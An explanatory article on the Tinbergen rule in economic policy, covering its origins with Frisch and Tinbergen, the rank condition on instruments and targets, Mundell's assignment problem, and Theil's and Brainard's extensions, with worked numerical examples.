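# The Tinbergen rule and the matching of policy instruments to market failures

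## What is the Tinbergen rule, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The Tinbergen rule is the principle in the theory of economic policy that a government can reach a set of independent targets only if it has at least as many independent instruments. A *target* is the value a policymaker wants an outcome to have, such as an unemployment rate of 3%. An *instrument* is a quantity or rule that the policymaker sets directly, such as the rate of income tax. Requiring independence prevents double counting. Two taxes that move employment and prices in exactly the same proportion count as one instrument, and a government that wants 97% of workers employed and 3% unemployed has only one target.

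The rule is named after Jan Tinbergen (1903–1994), a Dutch economist who trained as a physicist. He published the idea in the early 1950s, building on work by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, with whom he shared the first Nobel Prize in economics in 1969. Economists have since also used the name for the claim that each market failure (roughly, each way in which markets go wrong) needs its own policy instrument. The original rule does not prove this newer claim without further argument, but the two sound so alike that it is easy to cite the first as proof of the second.

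### From explaining the economy to steering it

Frisch and Tinbergen were pioneers of econometrics, which combines economic theory with mathematics and statistics, and their main tool was the model. In his Nobel lecture, *The Use of Models*, Tinbergen (1969) described building a model as listing the variables, writing down the equations they have to obey, and then testing those equations, usually by estimating their coefficients. He had estimated such a model for the whole Dutch economy in 1936.

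Before the war, economists built these models mostly to explain past booms and slumps, in the hope of predicting the next one. They took policy as given. *Entangled Economists* (Dekker, 2019), a history of the two men's collaboration, reports that Tinbergen did ask in the 1930s what a devaluation or a programme of public works would do to the economy, but that he could explore only a few such scenarios.

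Frisch wanted to do more than explain the economy. Bjerve (1995), in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway*, quotes him in 1932 calling it "an unworthy situation" that people should suffer regular crises in a world of real abundance. In 1947 he joined a United Nations sub-commission on employment and economic stability. Frustrated by its one-sided attention to inflation, he wrote a series of memoranda in which he tried to treat several policies together. The decisive one dates from the spring of 1949. *Memoranda and others*, the University of Oslo's dated list of his papers, includes a 58-page working version from 28 March 1949, titled "Price-wage-tax policies as instruments in maintaining optimal employment".

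In *A sketch*, an obituary of Frisch, Tinbergen (1974) traced the key ideas of the theory of economic policy to this memorandum. Frisch had sorted the variables of a model into four kinds: targets, instruments, "data", which the government cannot control (such as world market prices), and "other" variables, whose values the government does not care about in themselves. That autumn in Oslo, Frisch and his assistants were already using the method in what they called repercussion games, in which they wrote down the policy of a Labour, Conservative or Liberal government and worked out its consequences.

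Tinbergen encountered the same problem in government, as director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau from 1945 to 1955. His former student Pronk writes in *Eighteen Lessons from Tinbergen* that Tinbergen's job there was to develop models that could help with the country's reconstruction. The Bureau published a forecast every year. *Problems of planning economic policy* (Tinbergen 1998, a reprint of a 1959 article) explains that a separate chapter of the forecast estimated what would happen if the government changed taxes, wages, rents, public spending or social insurance. Readers who disliked the predicted outcome could see which changes might improve it.

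Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Publications by Year* lists a 1951 publication in which Tinbergen compared Frisch's model with "a simple Dutch planning model". The works that made the theory famous, the book *On the Theory of Economic Policy* and several articles, all date from 1952. Dekker concludes that Frisch made the theoretical breakthrough and Tinbergen made it public. Frisch left much of his best work in memoranda that only insiders read, and few economists now mention the one from 1949. Tinbergen wrote a short, practical book full of examples.

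### Turning the problem round

Suppose a government wants full employment and enough exports to pay for the country's imports. A pre-war analyst would take policy as given, putting this year's public spending and exchange rate into a model and solving for employment and the trade balance. The finance minister has the opposite problem. He knows what employment and trade balance he wants, and needs to work out how much to spend and where to set the exchange rate.

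Suppose the minister has only one instrument, public spending. When he raises it, firms hire and unemployment falls. But the newly employed spend part of their wages on foreign goods, and firms buy more foreign materials, so imports rise and the trade balance worsens. Some level of spending will bring full employment, but trade will balance at that level only by luck. If he instead cuts spending until trade balances, he must accept whatever level of unemployment results. He cannot use spending to change one outcome without also changing the other.

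Now suppose the minister also controls the exchange rate. A cheaper currency makes the country's exports cheaper abroad and foreign goods more expensive at home, which improves the trade balance and creates some jobs in the export industries. Since the exchange rate affects jobs and trade in a different proportion from public spending, the minister can look for a combination of the two that achieves both aims. Don (2004), in *How econometric models help policy makers*, reports that Tinbergen worked through nearly this case in his 1952 book, with production and the balance of payments as targets and government spending and the exchange rate as instruments.

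Government spending and the exchange rate each affect both jobs and trade, so a minister with targets for both has to solve for the two settings together. He cannot assign spending to jobs and the exchange rate to trade and have two departments set them separately. The Tinbergen rule concerns the number of instruments and does not assign each instrument to a target.

The rule follows from counting equations and unknowns. A model can determine as many unknowns as it has equations. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, pointed out that the known and unknown variables change places, wholly or partly, when one moves from explaining an economy to steering it. Each outcome that the government fixes in advance is no longer an unknown, but the number of equations stays the same, so an instrument must become an unknown in its place. A government that fixes two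 outcomes therefore needs two instruments. If it has more, it can usually choose among different combinations of them, but if it has fewer, it generally cannot achieve both outcomes.

The rule also requires the instruments to be independent, because a government may have enough instruments and still be unable to produce separate effects with them (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011, *The theory of economic policy*).

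Tinbergen thought that a government would ideally have a welfare function, a formula that ranks every possible state of the economy by how good it is for the people who live in it, and would pick the policy that scores highest. But nobody had such a formula, and he expected that in practice politicians would skip that stage and choose fixed numerical targets directly. Don describes the fixed targets as a short cut for this reason.

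In the 1959 article, Tinbergen gave a typical set of targets: full employment, balance-of-payments equilibrium, stable prices, an unchanged distribution of income, and investment at a certain percentage of national income. A government pursuing all five would need at least five independent instruments. Tinbergen admitted that a government aiming at fixed numbers ignores the possibility that changing the economic order, such as how markets work or who owns what, would make people better off than hitting every target.

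Frisch never accepted the short cut. He thought setting targets was primitive, and he spent years interviewing politicians to try to work out a proper preference function. He had a point in principle, and Tinbergen did not really dispute it, but governments found targets easier to use. Don compared the theory with how Dutch governments made policy around 2000. He counted the comparison of instruments with targets among the theory's main contributions because it was useful in discussions between ministers and their experts.

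### What economists mean by a market failure

Economists use a separate set of ideas to explain why an economy would miss its targets if the government did nothing, since a list of targets doesn't include the reasons.

A *market failure* is a reason why private decisions that make sense for each person leave society worse off than it could be. Overfishing is a standard example. Each crew gains by catching more this year, but together the crews deplete the fish stock.

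Many market failures are *externalities*, which are harms or benefits that a decision brings to people other than the decision-maker and that nobody pays for. The owner of a coal-fired power station pays for the coal, but not for the asthma of the people who live downwind. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door. Because nobody pays for these effects, people tend to do too much of what harms others and too little of what benefits others.

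Frisch thought he had found an externality at the centre of the labour market. According to *A fundamental externality in the labour market*, an article about this little-read part of his work, he argued in the late 1940s that the productivity of an extra hour of labour depends on how much labour the whole economy uses, as well as on how much the individual firm or farm uses. Someone deciding how long to work has no reason to consider that wider effect. The title of one of his January 1948 memoranda refers to a "tendency towards a sub-optimal employment" from this cause.

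A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A sea dike protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to contribute. Each owner is therefore tempted to let the neighbours pay, and a private company that tried to sell dikes house by house would soon go out of business.

A *knowledge spillover* is the part of the value of research that goes to others who learn from it without paying. For example, a firm might spend ten years developing a better battery, and a competitor might then buy one, take it apart and copy the design. Because companies aren't paid for this positive externality, they do less research than would be good for society.

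The classic correction for a harmful externality is the *Pigouvian tax*, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou. It equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. If one more tonne of soot does €40 of damage to the neighbours, the tax is €40 a tonne. The owner of the power station will then remove any soot that costs less than €40 a tonne to remove and pay the tax on the rest, so no official has to tell him how much to cut. A subsidy can similarly encourage an activity that benefits others.

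### Two claims under one name

Tinbergen did not argue that each market failure needs its own policy instrument. Extending his rule this way can seem natural because a Pigouvian tax is an instrument in his sense, since the government sets its rate directly. The usual example is climate policy, which involves two market failures. Burning fuel harms people who have no say in the matter, and inventors of cleaner technology lose part of their reward to imitators. The extended rule therefore calls for two instruments, a price on emissions and support for research. Using both may well be good policy.

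Tinbergen's own version of the rule, the target version, concerns numerical targets that a policymaker has already chosen. It does not explain how those targets are chosen or whether they are wise. A government that wants a trade surplus for prestige needs as many instruments as one that wants to end mass unemployment. The rule also applies whether or not markets work well, since even a perfectly efficient economy could miss a policymaker's target.

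The market-failure version of the rule doesn't require numerical targets. Its aim is to make society as well off as possible, a problem Tinbergen avoided with his short cut. A knowledge spillover, for example, is a reason firms do too little research, not a target level of research. Before the count can apply, someone has to translate the market failures into targets and show that the targets are independent and equal in number to the failures. The market-failure version also gives each failure its own instrument, whereas the minister had to solve for his budget and exchange rate together.

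Tinbergen treated fixed targets and market failures as separate subjects. In his 1959 article, fixed targets are part of short-term policy, the quarterly or yearly adjustment of taxes, spending and credit. He left the question of how far free markets serve the general welfare to welfare economics, and remarked only that free competition meets some of the conditions for the greatest welfare but not others. Don adds that Tinbergen's 1952 method expressly excluded reforms, meaning changes to the institutions within which people trade and work. Yet people who argue from market failures are often asking for a new institution, such as a country's first market in emission permits.

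The market-failure version might still be true, and in many cases it is a good guide, but it needs its own argument, which has to account for cases where one instrument can correct two failures. Suppose a quarry covers nearby washing lines in dust and cracks the walls of nearby houses, both in proportion to the stone it digs out. The dust and the cracked walls are separate externalities, but if digging less is the only way to reduce either, a single tax on each tonne of stone can correct both.

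## Why must there be as many independent instruments as targets?

Counting equations and unknowns explains why a government needs enough instruments, but explaining why they have to be independent requires writing down the model and looking at how each instrument affects each target.

### The linear model

Tinbergen kept Frisch's four kinds of variable and gave each a letter: *y* for targets, *z* for instruments, *u* for data and *x* for the others. He assumed that the equations were linear, meaning that each variable is multiplied by a constant and the results are added up. This assumption introduces little error for small changes in policy, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, but it can introduce large errors for bigger changes.

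Take an invented example. A regional government wants more jobs (*y*₁) and more homes (*y*₂), both counted in thousands. It can pay for brick houses (*z*₁) or for houses assembled from imported panels (*z*₂), and it counts its spending on each in units of €100 million. Both programmes employ local builders, and the brick houses also create work at the local brickworks. The brickworks' output (*x*) is an "other" variable, since the government doesn't care how many bricks the region makes. The data are the jobs that depend on foreign demand for the region's exports (*u*₁) and the homes that private builders would put up anyway (*u*₂). Suppose the equations are:

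*x* = *z*₁

*y*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *x* + *u*₁

*y*₂ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *u*₂

To explain the region's economy, one solves these three equations for *x*, *y*₁ and *y*₂, whereas to choose a policy, one solves them for *x*, *z*₁ and *z*₂. In general, explaining an economy with *K* targets and *J* other variables takes *K* + *J* equations. With *L* instruments, the policy problem has *L* + *J* unknowns, which equals the number of equations only if *K* = *L*.

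The other variables add *J* to both sides, so they make no difference to the count, and one can use *J* of the equations to get rid of them. Here that means putting *z*₁ in place of *x*:

*y*₁ = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *u*₁

*y*₂ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *u*₂

Economists write the result for any number of targets and instruments as *y* = *Pz* + *s*, where *y* lists the targets and *z* lists the instruments. *P* is a table with a row for each target and a column for each instrument. Each entry is the change in one target when one instrument rises by a unit and everything else stays the same. In the example, the rows of *P* are (2, 1) and (1, 1). The term *s*, which depends only on the data, is what the targets would be if the government did nothing.

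Suppose for now that *s* is zero and the government wants 8,000 jobs and 5,000 homes. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *z*₁ = 3, and then *z*₂ must be 2, so the government should spend €300 million on brick houses and €200 million on panel houses. For any pair of targets, the same steps give *z*₁ = *y*₁ − *y*₂ and *z*₂ = 2*y*₂ − *y*₁. Each pair of targets therefore has exactly one pair of budgets that produces it, at least on paper.

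### When two instruments count as one

Now suppose the government drops the panel houses and starts a second brick programme instead, on land it already owns. Because it has no land to buy, each €100 million builds twice as many houses and employs twice as many people:

*y*₁ = 2*z*₁ + 4*z*₂

*y*₂ = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂

The number of jobs is now twice the number of homes, however the government divides its money. Many budgets produce 10,000 jobs and 5,000 homes, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), but none produces 8,000 jobs and 5,000 homes. The government still has two programmes with two budgets, but for these two targets, spending on the second programme has the same effect as spending a larger amount on the first.

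The *rank* of *P* measures this. Each column of *P* shows the direction in which one instrument moves the targets. The rank is the number of columns left after discarding, one at a time, any column that a mix of the remaining columns could replace. It was two with the panel houses and is one with the two brick programmes. A government can reach every possible combination of *K* targets if and only if the rank of *P* is *K*. Since the rank cannot exceed the number of columns, *K* targets need at least *K* instruments, which is the Tinbergen rule. But having *K* columns does not guarantee a rank of *K*. In *System-Theoretic Trends in Econometrics*, Schumacher describes the count of instruments as a necessary condition, while the rank condition determines whether the government can reach any targets it chooses.

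Comparing instruments two at a time can miss a shortage of independent instruments. Suppose there are three targets, and one unit of the first instrument changes them by (1, 0, 1), one unit of the second by (0, 1, 1), and one unit of the third by (1, 1, 2). No two instruments have proportional effects, but one unit of the third has the same effect as one unit each of the first and second combined. The rank is therefore two, and the change in the third target always equals the sum of the changes in the other two.

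The same test identifies targets that are not independent, such as 97% employment and 3% unemployment. One row of the table is the other with the signs reversed, so the rank is one. One instrument is enough if the two targets add up to 100%, and no number of instruments can achieve both if they don't.

A government can also have as many instruments as targets overall but too many for some targets and too few for others. Tinbergen illustrated this with four equations and four unknowns. In policy terms, suppose that three instruments affect only the first two targets, and only the fourth affects the last two. The government can then reach the first two targets in infinitely many ways, but it can reach the last two only if the combination it wants happens to be one that the fourth instrument can produce.

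One can spot this kind of failure without knowing the coefficients. The method is to draw an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, then look for a path to each target from a different instrument, with no two paths sharing a variable. If no such set of paths exists, the government cannot control the targets separately, whatever the coefficients are. In Tinbergen's illustration, the paths to the last two targets would both have to start from the fourth instrument. If the paths do exist, the government can control the targets separately unless the coefficients happen to have values that prevent it, as they do with the two brick programmes.

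### What extra instruments are for

Suppose the region goes back to brick and panel houses and adds a third programme (*z*₃), which pays people to renovate schools. Each €100 million creates 1,000 jobs and no homes:

*y*₁ = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃

*y*₂ = *z*₁ + *z*₂

The old budgets of €300 million and €200 million still give 8,000 jobs and 5,000 homes, with nothing spent on schools. But so do budgets of (2, 3, 1), (1, 4, 2) and (0, 5, 3), in hundreds of millions of euros. Tinbergen called a policy like this indeterminate, and said the government would have to specify its target more exactly. It might ask for the cheapest combination, which includes no renovation. Or it might want renovated schools as well, in which case it has three targets and no spare instrument.

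Spare instruments are also useful when another instrument cannot go far enough. Suppose the government wants 8,000 jobs but only 3,000 homes. With the two housing programmes alone, the equations give *z*₁ = 5 and *z*₂ = −2. The rank condition holds, but the government cannot spend minus €200 million on panel houses. If it can also renovate schools, it can meet both targets by spending €300 million on brick houses, €200 million on schools and nothing on panel houses.

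### Limits on instruments

The negative budget is an example of a general problem. The rank condition assumes that a government can set its instruments at any value, but it usually can't. Prices and quantities cannot fall below zero, and in rich countries it is almost impossible to cut wages in money terms. In the housing example, both budgets are zero or more only if there are at least as many jobs as homes and at most twice as many. The government can reach any target within that range but none outside it, even though its two instruments are independent.

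When an instrument reaches its limit, its value is fixed, so the policy problem has one fewer unknown but the same number of equations. The government then has to find another instrument or give up a target. For example, a country that cannot balance its foreign payments with its existing instruments might take out a foreign loan. If there are several limits and some spare instruments, a range of settings is feasible, and the government can look for the best one. Mathematicians call this linear programming.

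According to Don, Tinbergen expected that the first solution to a policy problem would usually break some technical, social or political limit, and that policymakers and experts would then add limits one by one until they found a workable solution. Don attributes a technically impossible solution, such as a negative price, to a model that is incomplete or holds only for small changes. He attributes a politically unacceptable solution to fixed targets that were a poor substitute for what people actually wanted.

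### Nearly collinear instruments

Economists call instruments *collinear* when their effects are in fixed proportion, as with the two brick programmes. Exactly collinear instruments are rare, but nearly collinear ones are more common and cause almost as much trouble.

Suppose the second brick programme builds slightly more homes for the same number of jobs, so that *y*₁ = 2*z*₁ + 4*z*₂ and *y*₂ = *z*₁ + 2.1*z*₂. The rank is now two, so a solution exists for 8,000 jobs and 5,000 homes. But the government would have to spend €1 billion on the second programme and minus €1.6 billion on the first. For 8,000 jobs and 4,000 homes, it would need only €400 million on the first programme and nothing on the second. When two instruments have almost the same effects, changing one target without changing the other in proportion requires large changes in the two instruments, in opposite directions.

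The American economist James Tobin thought governments were in roughly this position with their two main tools for managing the economy, monetary policy (mostly setting interest rates) and fiscal policy (taxes and public spending). The economist Alan Blinder had at first been optimistic that policymakers had enough tools, because there seemed to be so many, especially on the fiscal side. He later qualified this, suspecting that every new tool would bring a new goal with it. In response, Tobin (1982) argued that the number of tools made no difference, because fiscal and monetary instruments were "virtually collinear" in their effects on unemployment and inflation.

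A cut in interest rates encourages people to borrow and spend, and a tax cut leaves them with more money to spend. In both cases firms sell more, hire more and eventually raise their prices. If the two policies work only by changing total spending, then a tax cut and an interest rate cut that create the same number of jobs will also cause about the same amount of inflation, so a government cannot combine them to get both more jobs and lower inflation.

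Whether instruments are independent depends on the targets. For a government that cares about employment and inflation, monetary and fiscal policy are little more than one instrument. *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* (Tobin, 1990) allows one exception, for small and temporary effects on exchange rates. It also points out that the mix of the two policies affects how national output is divided between investment and consumption. Low interest rates with high taxes favour investment, while high interest rates with low taxes favour consumption. Monetary and fiscal policy are therefore two instruments for a government that cares about employment and investment.

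Timing can also separate instruments. Schumacher describes an extension of the rule in which the government wants its targets to follow a chosen path over time. The condition is still one of rank, but the table must now record each instrument's effect on each target in every later period as well as its immediate effect. Suppose the second of the two exactly collinear programmes creates its jobs this year but finishes its houses next year. Its effects are no longer a copy of the first programme's, so the dynamic rank condition holds. The government could in principle have 8,000 jobs and 5,000 homes every year, but only by raising spending on the first programme by €100 million each year and cutting spending on the second by €50 million each year. The second budget would fall below zero within a few years, so the extra freedom that comes from timing may not last.

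### Does each target have its own instrument?

Each target has its own instrument only if every instrument affects one target and leaves the others alone, so that the only nonzero entries in the table *P* are on the diagonal. Tinbergen thought this was usually not the case. People often take his rule to mean that targets and instruments are paired in this way, and he noticed the same habit among politicians, who might think of a tax rate as the way to balance the budget, the exchange rate as the way to balance foreign payments, and the wage rate as the way to create jobs.

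The region with brick and panel houses has no separate instrument for each target, so the government may have to change both housing budgets even when only jobs are affected. Suppose foreign demand falls and the region loses 1,000 jobs, so that *u*₁ is −1, while the number of homes stays the same. If each target had its own programme, the government would adjust only the jobs programme. With only the two housing budgets, it must raise spending on brick houses from €300 million to €400 million and cut spending on panel houses from €200 million to €100 million to restore 8,000 jobs while keeping 5,000 homes.

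Between this case and a perfect one-to-one match there is a useful middle case. Suppose that foreign crews put up the panel houses, so that this programme creates no local jobs:

*y*₁ = 2*z*₁

*y*₂ = *z*₁ + *z*₂

Only brick houses now affect employment. An employment minister who wants 8,000 jobs can set the brick budget at €400 million without consulting anyone. The housing minister sees that this will provide 4,000 of the 5,000 homes and spends €100 million on panel houses for the rest. The housing minister needs to know the brick budget to work out how many panel houses to buy. Economists call such a system *triangular*, because all the entries of *P* on one side of the diagonal are zero. The government can take its decisions one after another, and each minister can ignore those who decide later. The American economist Herbert Simon called the position of each unknown in this sequence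 its "order".

Larger models may be triangular in blocks, so that several instruments have to be set together before the next group is set. The positions of the zeros in the table therefore determine how far a government can divide its decisions among ministries without making mistakes.

### Mundell's assignment problem

In practice, governments divide these decisions whether or not the table has zeros in the right places. A central bank usually sets interest rates and a treasury sets the budget. Each may focus mainly on one target and adjust its own instrument until that target is met. The *assignment problem* is the question of which authority should be responsible for which target.

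Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, considered a country that does not want to change its exchange rate or restrict trade. Its two targets are internal and external balance. Internal balance means just enough demand for the country's output to keep everyone employed without inflation. External balance means that the trade surplus equals the net outflow of investment. Its two instruments are the interest rate and the government's budget surplus.

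A country with both unemployment and a payments deficit seems stuck, like the finance minister who had only public spending to work with. A textbook chapter, *Policy Implications of the Mundell-Fleming Model, and the Assignment Problem*, calls this a "dilemma case". Mundell's solution was to raise interest rates and cut taxes at the same time. Higher interest rates attract money from abroad, and lower taxes keep people in work.

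The interest rate and the budget surplus are independent instruments only if investors move money across borders to earn higher interest rates. If they did not, both instruments would affect foreign payments only through imports, which depend on total spending. The two instruments would then be collinear, as Tobin thought they were for unemployment and inflation. Because investors do respond to interest rates, raising the interest rate improves the payments balance more than running a budget surplus that reduces spending by the same amount.

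An invented example that fits Mundell's assumptions shows why the assignment matters. Suppose each quarter-point rise in the interest rate reduces spending by €1 billion and improves the payments balance by €1 billion, half through lower imports and half through money from abroad. Each extra €1 billion of budget surplus also reduces spending by €1 billion, but improves the payments balance by only €0.5 billion, all through lower imports. At the start, the interest rate is one point below the level the country needs, and the budget surplus is €4 billion above the level needed. The effects on spending cancel, so the country has full employment but a payments deficit of €2 billion.

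Suppose the central bank manages foreign payments and the treasury manages employment. The central bank raises the interest rate by half a point, which closes the payments deficit but cuts spending by €2 billion and puts people out of work. The treasury responds by cutting taxes until the budget surplus has fallen by €2 billion. This restores full employment, but imports also recover, creating a new payments deficit of €1 billion. That is half the original deficit, and the next round halves it again.

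If the jobs are swapped, the treasury has to close the €2 billion payments deficit. Because the budget has only a weak effect on payments, the treasury must raise the budget surplus by €4 billion, which cuts spending by the same amount and causes a recession. The central bank then lowers the interest rate by a full point to restore employment. Spending and imports return to where they were, but investors now move their money abroad, and the payments deficit doubles to €4 billion.

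| | Central bank on payments, treasury on jobs | | | Treasury on payments, central bank on jobs | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Interest rate too low by | Surplus too high by | Payments deficit | Interest rate too low by | Surplus too high by | Payments deficit |
| Start | 1 point | €4bn | €2bn | 1 point | €4bn | €2bn |
| Round 1 | 0.5 points | €2bn | €1bn | 2 points | €8bn | €4bn |
| Round 2 | 0.25 points | €1bn | €0.5bn | 4 points | €16bn | €8bn |
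| Round 3 | 0.125 points | €0.5bn | €0.25bn | 8 points | €32bn | €16bn |

If the instruments are assigned to the wrong targets, the two authorities drive the economy further and further from a solution that a single minister could reach in one step. This happens even though each authority calculates correctly and responds sensibly to its own target at every step.

Mundell concluded from this that each policy should be paired with the objective on which it has the most influence, which he called the Principle of Effective Market Classification. "Most" here means relative to the other instrument. In the example, the interest rate and the budget affect spending equally, but the budget should still be assigned to jobs because it affects payments less than the interest rate does. The ratio of an instrument's effect on payments to its effect on spending is 1 for the interest rate and 0.5 for the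 budget. Each round multiplies the deficit by the smaller ratio divided by the larger, or 0.5, under the right assignment, and by the inverse, 2, under the wrong one. If the two ratios were equal, the instruments would be collinear and neither assignment would reduce the deficit.

Mundell noted that the result also holds if the authorities adjust at the same time rather than taking turns. The choice of assignment matters less when a country has inflation and a payments deficit, or a recession and a surplus, because both instruments should then move in the same direction under either assignment. Mundell also admitted that the right and wrong assignments could switch if investors hardly responded to interest rates, purchases of imported goods responded to them strongly, and people spent a large share of any extra money on imports. He thought this unlikely in practice.

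A government that knew every entry in the table *P* could solve for both settings at once and would not need to assign each instrument to a target. Enders and Lapan, in *The Assignment Problem and the Speed of Adjustment*, describe Mundell's question as how to reach both targets when the government does not know the economy's underlying parameters. With the right assignment, each authority needs to know only whether its own target is too high or too low, and which way to move its instrument. Even a government that doesn't want to divide the work can use Mundell's analysis. If it sees a deficit and a recession together, it can infer that its interest rate is too low and its budget surplus too high.

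Mundell regarded his principle as a necessary companion to Tinbergen's. The Tinbergen rule concerns whether a solution exists and where it is, while Mundell's principle concerns whether a given way of adjusting policy will lead there. Pairing each instrument with one target can therefore be a workable way to divide responsibility, even though Tinbergen rejected it as a description of the economy. It works in the region with brick and panel houses if one office adjusts the brick budget until there are 8,000 jobs and another adjusts the panel budget until there are 5,000 homes. The brick budget goes from €400 million to €350 million to €325 million, approaching the €300 million that solves both equations. If the offices swap targets, the panel budget is negative after the first round.

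Mundell's two authorities had different targets, but Acocella and colleagues apply the rule to authorities that share a target and disagree about its value. Suppose a treasury wants 3% unemployment, a central bank wants 5%, and neither has any other target. Each has one instrument, so each satisfies the Tinbergen rule on its own, but unemployment cannot be both 3% and 5%. Whenever the treasury spends more, the central bank will raise interest rates, and there is no pair of settings at which both would stop. If only one authority has enough instruments for all its targets, it gets the value it wants, and the other's policies have no effect on the shared target.

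## What if there are too few instruments, or their effects are uncertain?

A government must still choose a policy when it has fewer independent instruments than targets or isn't sure what its instruments do, but Tinbergen's fixed targets give it little guidance. Henri Theil, a Dutch econometrician, took up both problems in the 1950s. Theil (1956), in *On the Theory of Economic Policy*, praised Tinbergen's analysis as clear, simple and well suited to further development, but saw gaps in it. Acocella and colleagues list four difficulties that Theil raised: uncertainty about the data, about the model and about what other decision-makers will do, and the choice of target values.

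### Theil's loss function

When there are too few instruments, Theil proposed getting as close to the targets as possible. He measured closeness with a *loss function*, a formula that squares the miss on each target, multiplies each square by a weight and adds up the results. The best policy is the one with the smallest loss.

Take the region that wants 8,000 jobs and 5,000 homes, and suppose the supplier of panel houses goes bankrupt. Only brick houses are left, and each €100 million spent on them creates 2,000 jobs and 1,000 homes. A budget of €400 million gives the right number of jobs but only 4,000 homes. A budget of €500 million gives the right number of homes but 10,000 jobs. In the units used before, the loss is

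*L* = *w*₁(2*z*₁ − 8)² + *w*₂(*z*₁ − 5)²

where *w*₁ is the weight on jobs and *w*₂ the weight on homes. If both weights are 1, the loss is smallest at *z*₁ = 4.2. The region spends €420 million and gets 8,400 jobs and 4,200 homes, which is 400 jobs too many and 800 homes too few. The loss is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, compared with 1 for a budget of €400 million and 4 for a budget of €500 million.

Other weights give other budgets:

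| Weight on jobs : weight on homes | Brick budget | Jobs | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| jobs only | €400m | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 : 1 | €406m | 8,120 | 4,060 |
| 1 : 1 | €420m | 8,400 | 4,200 |
| 1 : 4 | €450m | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 1 : 16 | €480m | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| homes only | €500m | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The government can't choose a row from the model of the economy alone. It also has to make a value judgment about how much a missing home matters compared with a surplus job. It didn't need to do this when it also had panel houses, because the same two budgets brought the loss to zero whatever the weights were. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo point out in *Non-neutrality of economic policy* (2005) that Tinbergen's solution is the special case of Theil's in which there are enough instruments. A government that can tax emissions but cannot subsidise research has too few, so it has to make the same kind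 of compromise.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on the units. If the housing ministry counted homes in hundreds instead of thousands, every squared miss on homes would be 100 times as large, and equal weights would give a budget of €496 million.

Squaring the misses makes large ones count much more heavily than small ones. Closing the last small gap on any target is therefore worth very little, so a government with too few instruments will usually miss all its targets slightly. This does not hold when the problem splits into separate parts. If the region also had a target for the depth of its harbour, and a dredging budget that affected nothing else, it would get the depth exactly right and still have to compromise between jobs and homes.

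Squaring also treats 400 surplus jobs as just as bad as 400 missing ones. A region that would welcome the extra jobs should count only shortfalls, and a budget of €500 million then meets all its targets. It was short of instruments because it insisted on an exact number of jobs. But the region may also want to keep spending low. Theil let the instruments themselves enter the loss function, and low spending then works like an additional target. With that target, even a region with both housing programmes has too few instruments.

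Tinbergen had set fixed targets partly because nobody could write down a full welfare function, and Theil's weights bring back some of that difficulty. Tinbergen (1989) still listed the use of quadratic functions to express targets among Theil's imaginative contributions in a letter recommending him for the Nobel prize in economics.

### When effects are uncertain

So far the government has known exactly how many jobs and homes its money would produce. Suppose instead that it has one target, with a desired value of 10, and one instrument, and that the outcome is *y* = 2*z* + *u*, where *u* is the effect of unpredictable outside events and averages zero. The expected squared miss is (2*z* − 10)² plus the variance of *u*. Since the government cannot change that variance, it should set *z* to 5, just as it would if it knew that *u* would be zero. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*,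 a concept that Tinbergen credits to Theil in his letter.

Certainty equivalence fails if the government is unsure how strongly its instrument works, as the American economist Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed. Suppose that one unit of the instrument raises the outcome by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared miss is now

(2*z* − 10)² + *z*²

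The second term is the variance of the outcome, which now grows with the size of the policy because doubling the policy doubles the error. If *z* is 5, the outcome is right on average, but the expected squared miss is 25. The best setting is 4. The outcome then averages 8, which is 2 below the target and adds 4 to the expected squared miss, but the variance falls to 16, for a total of 20. The government aims below its target because the lower variance more than offsets the average shortfall.

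How cautious a policymaker should be depends on the ratio of the instrument's average effect to the standard deviation of that effect. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, worked this out for a central bank responding to a fall in demand. If the ratio is 2, as in the example, the bank should make 80% of the change it would make under certainty. If the ratio is 1, it should make half, so the bank should still act even when the effect is considerably uncertain.

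Williams, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, was answering critics who thought the US central bank was doing too little about unemployment. They pointed to forecasts in which unemployment stayed too high and inflation too low for years. He replied that such forecasts do not prove a mistake, since a bank that follows Brainard's advice expects to fall short of its target. In the example, the best policy gives a forecast of 8 against a target of 10. This defence works only if the uncertainty is large, and Williams's simple model leaves out what a bank might learn by acting and watching the result. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the problem to many periods and shows that gradual adjustment is, in general, the best policy.

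Suppose the government also has a second instrument with an average effect of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Under certainty it would be redundant, since one instrument is enough for one target. Under uncertainty the government should use both equally, at about 2.2 each. The outcome then averages 8.9, and the expected squared miss falls from 20 to about 11.1. A third instrument of the same kind would cut it to 7.7. Using several instruments reduces risk in the same way as spreading savings over several shares, because when one turns out weaker than expected, another may turn out stronger.

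Brainard concluded that a government should in general use all its instruments even if it has only one target. Even a less effective instrument can be worth using. If the second instrument has an average effect of only 1, with the same standard deviation of 1, the government should still set it at about 1.7 and the first at about 3.3, which reduces the expected squared miss to 16.7. The Tinbergen rule gives the smallest number of instruments that can work, and uncertainty is a reason to want more.

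The benefit depends on the errors being at least partly separate. If the two instruments always turned out too weak or too strong together, the second would add nothing and the expected squared miss would stay at 20. Williams describes a worse case, in which a central bank's bond purchases affect the economy through much the same channel as its interest rate cuts, so any uncertainty about that channel applies to both. The bank is also unsure how much bond purchases move the channel. In his model, the bank should not buy bonds until it has cut the interest rate as far as it can, which he takes to be zero.

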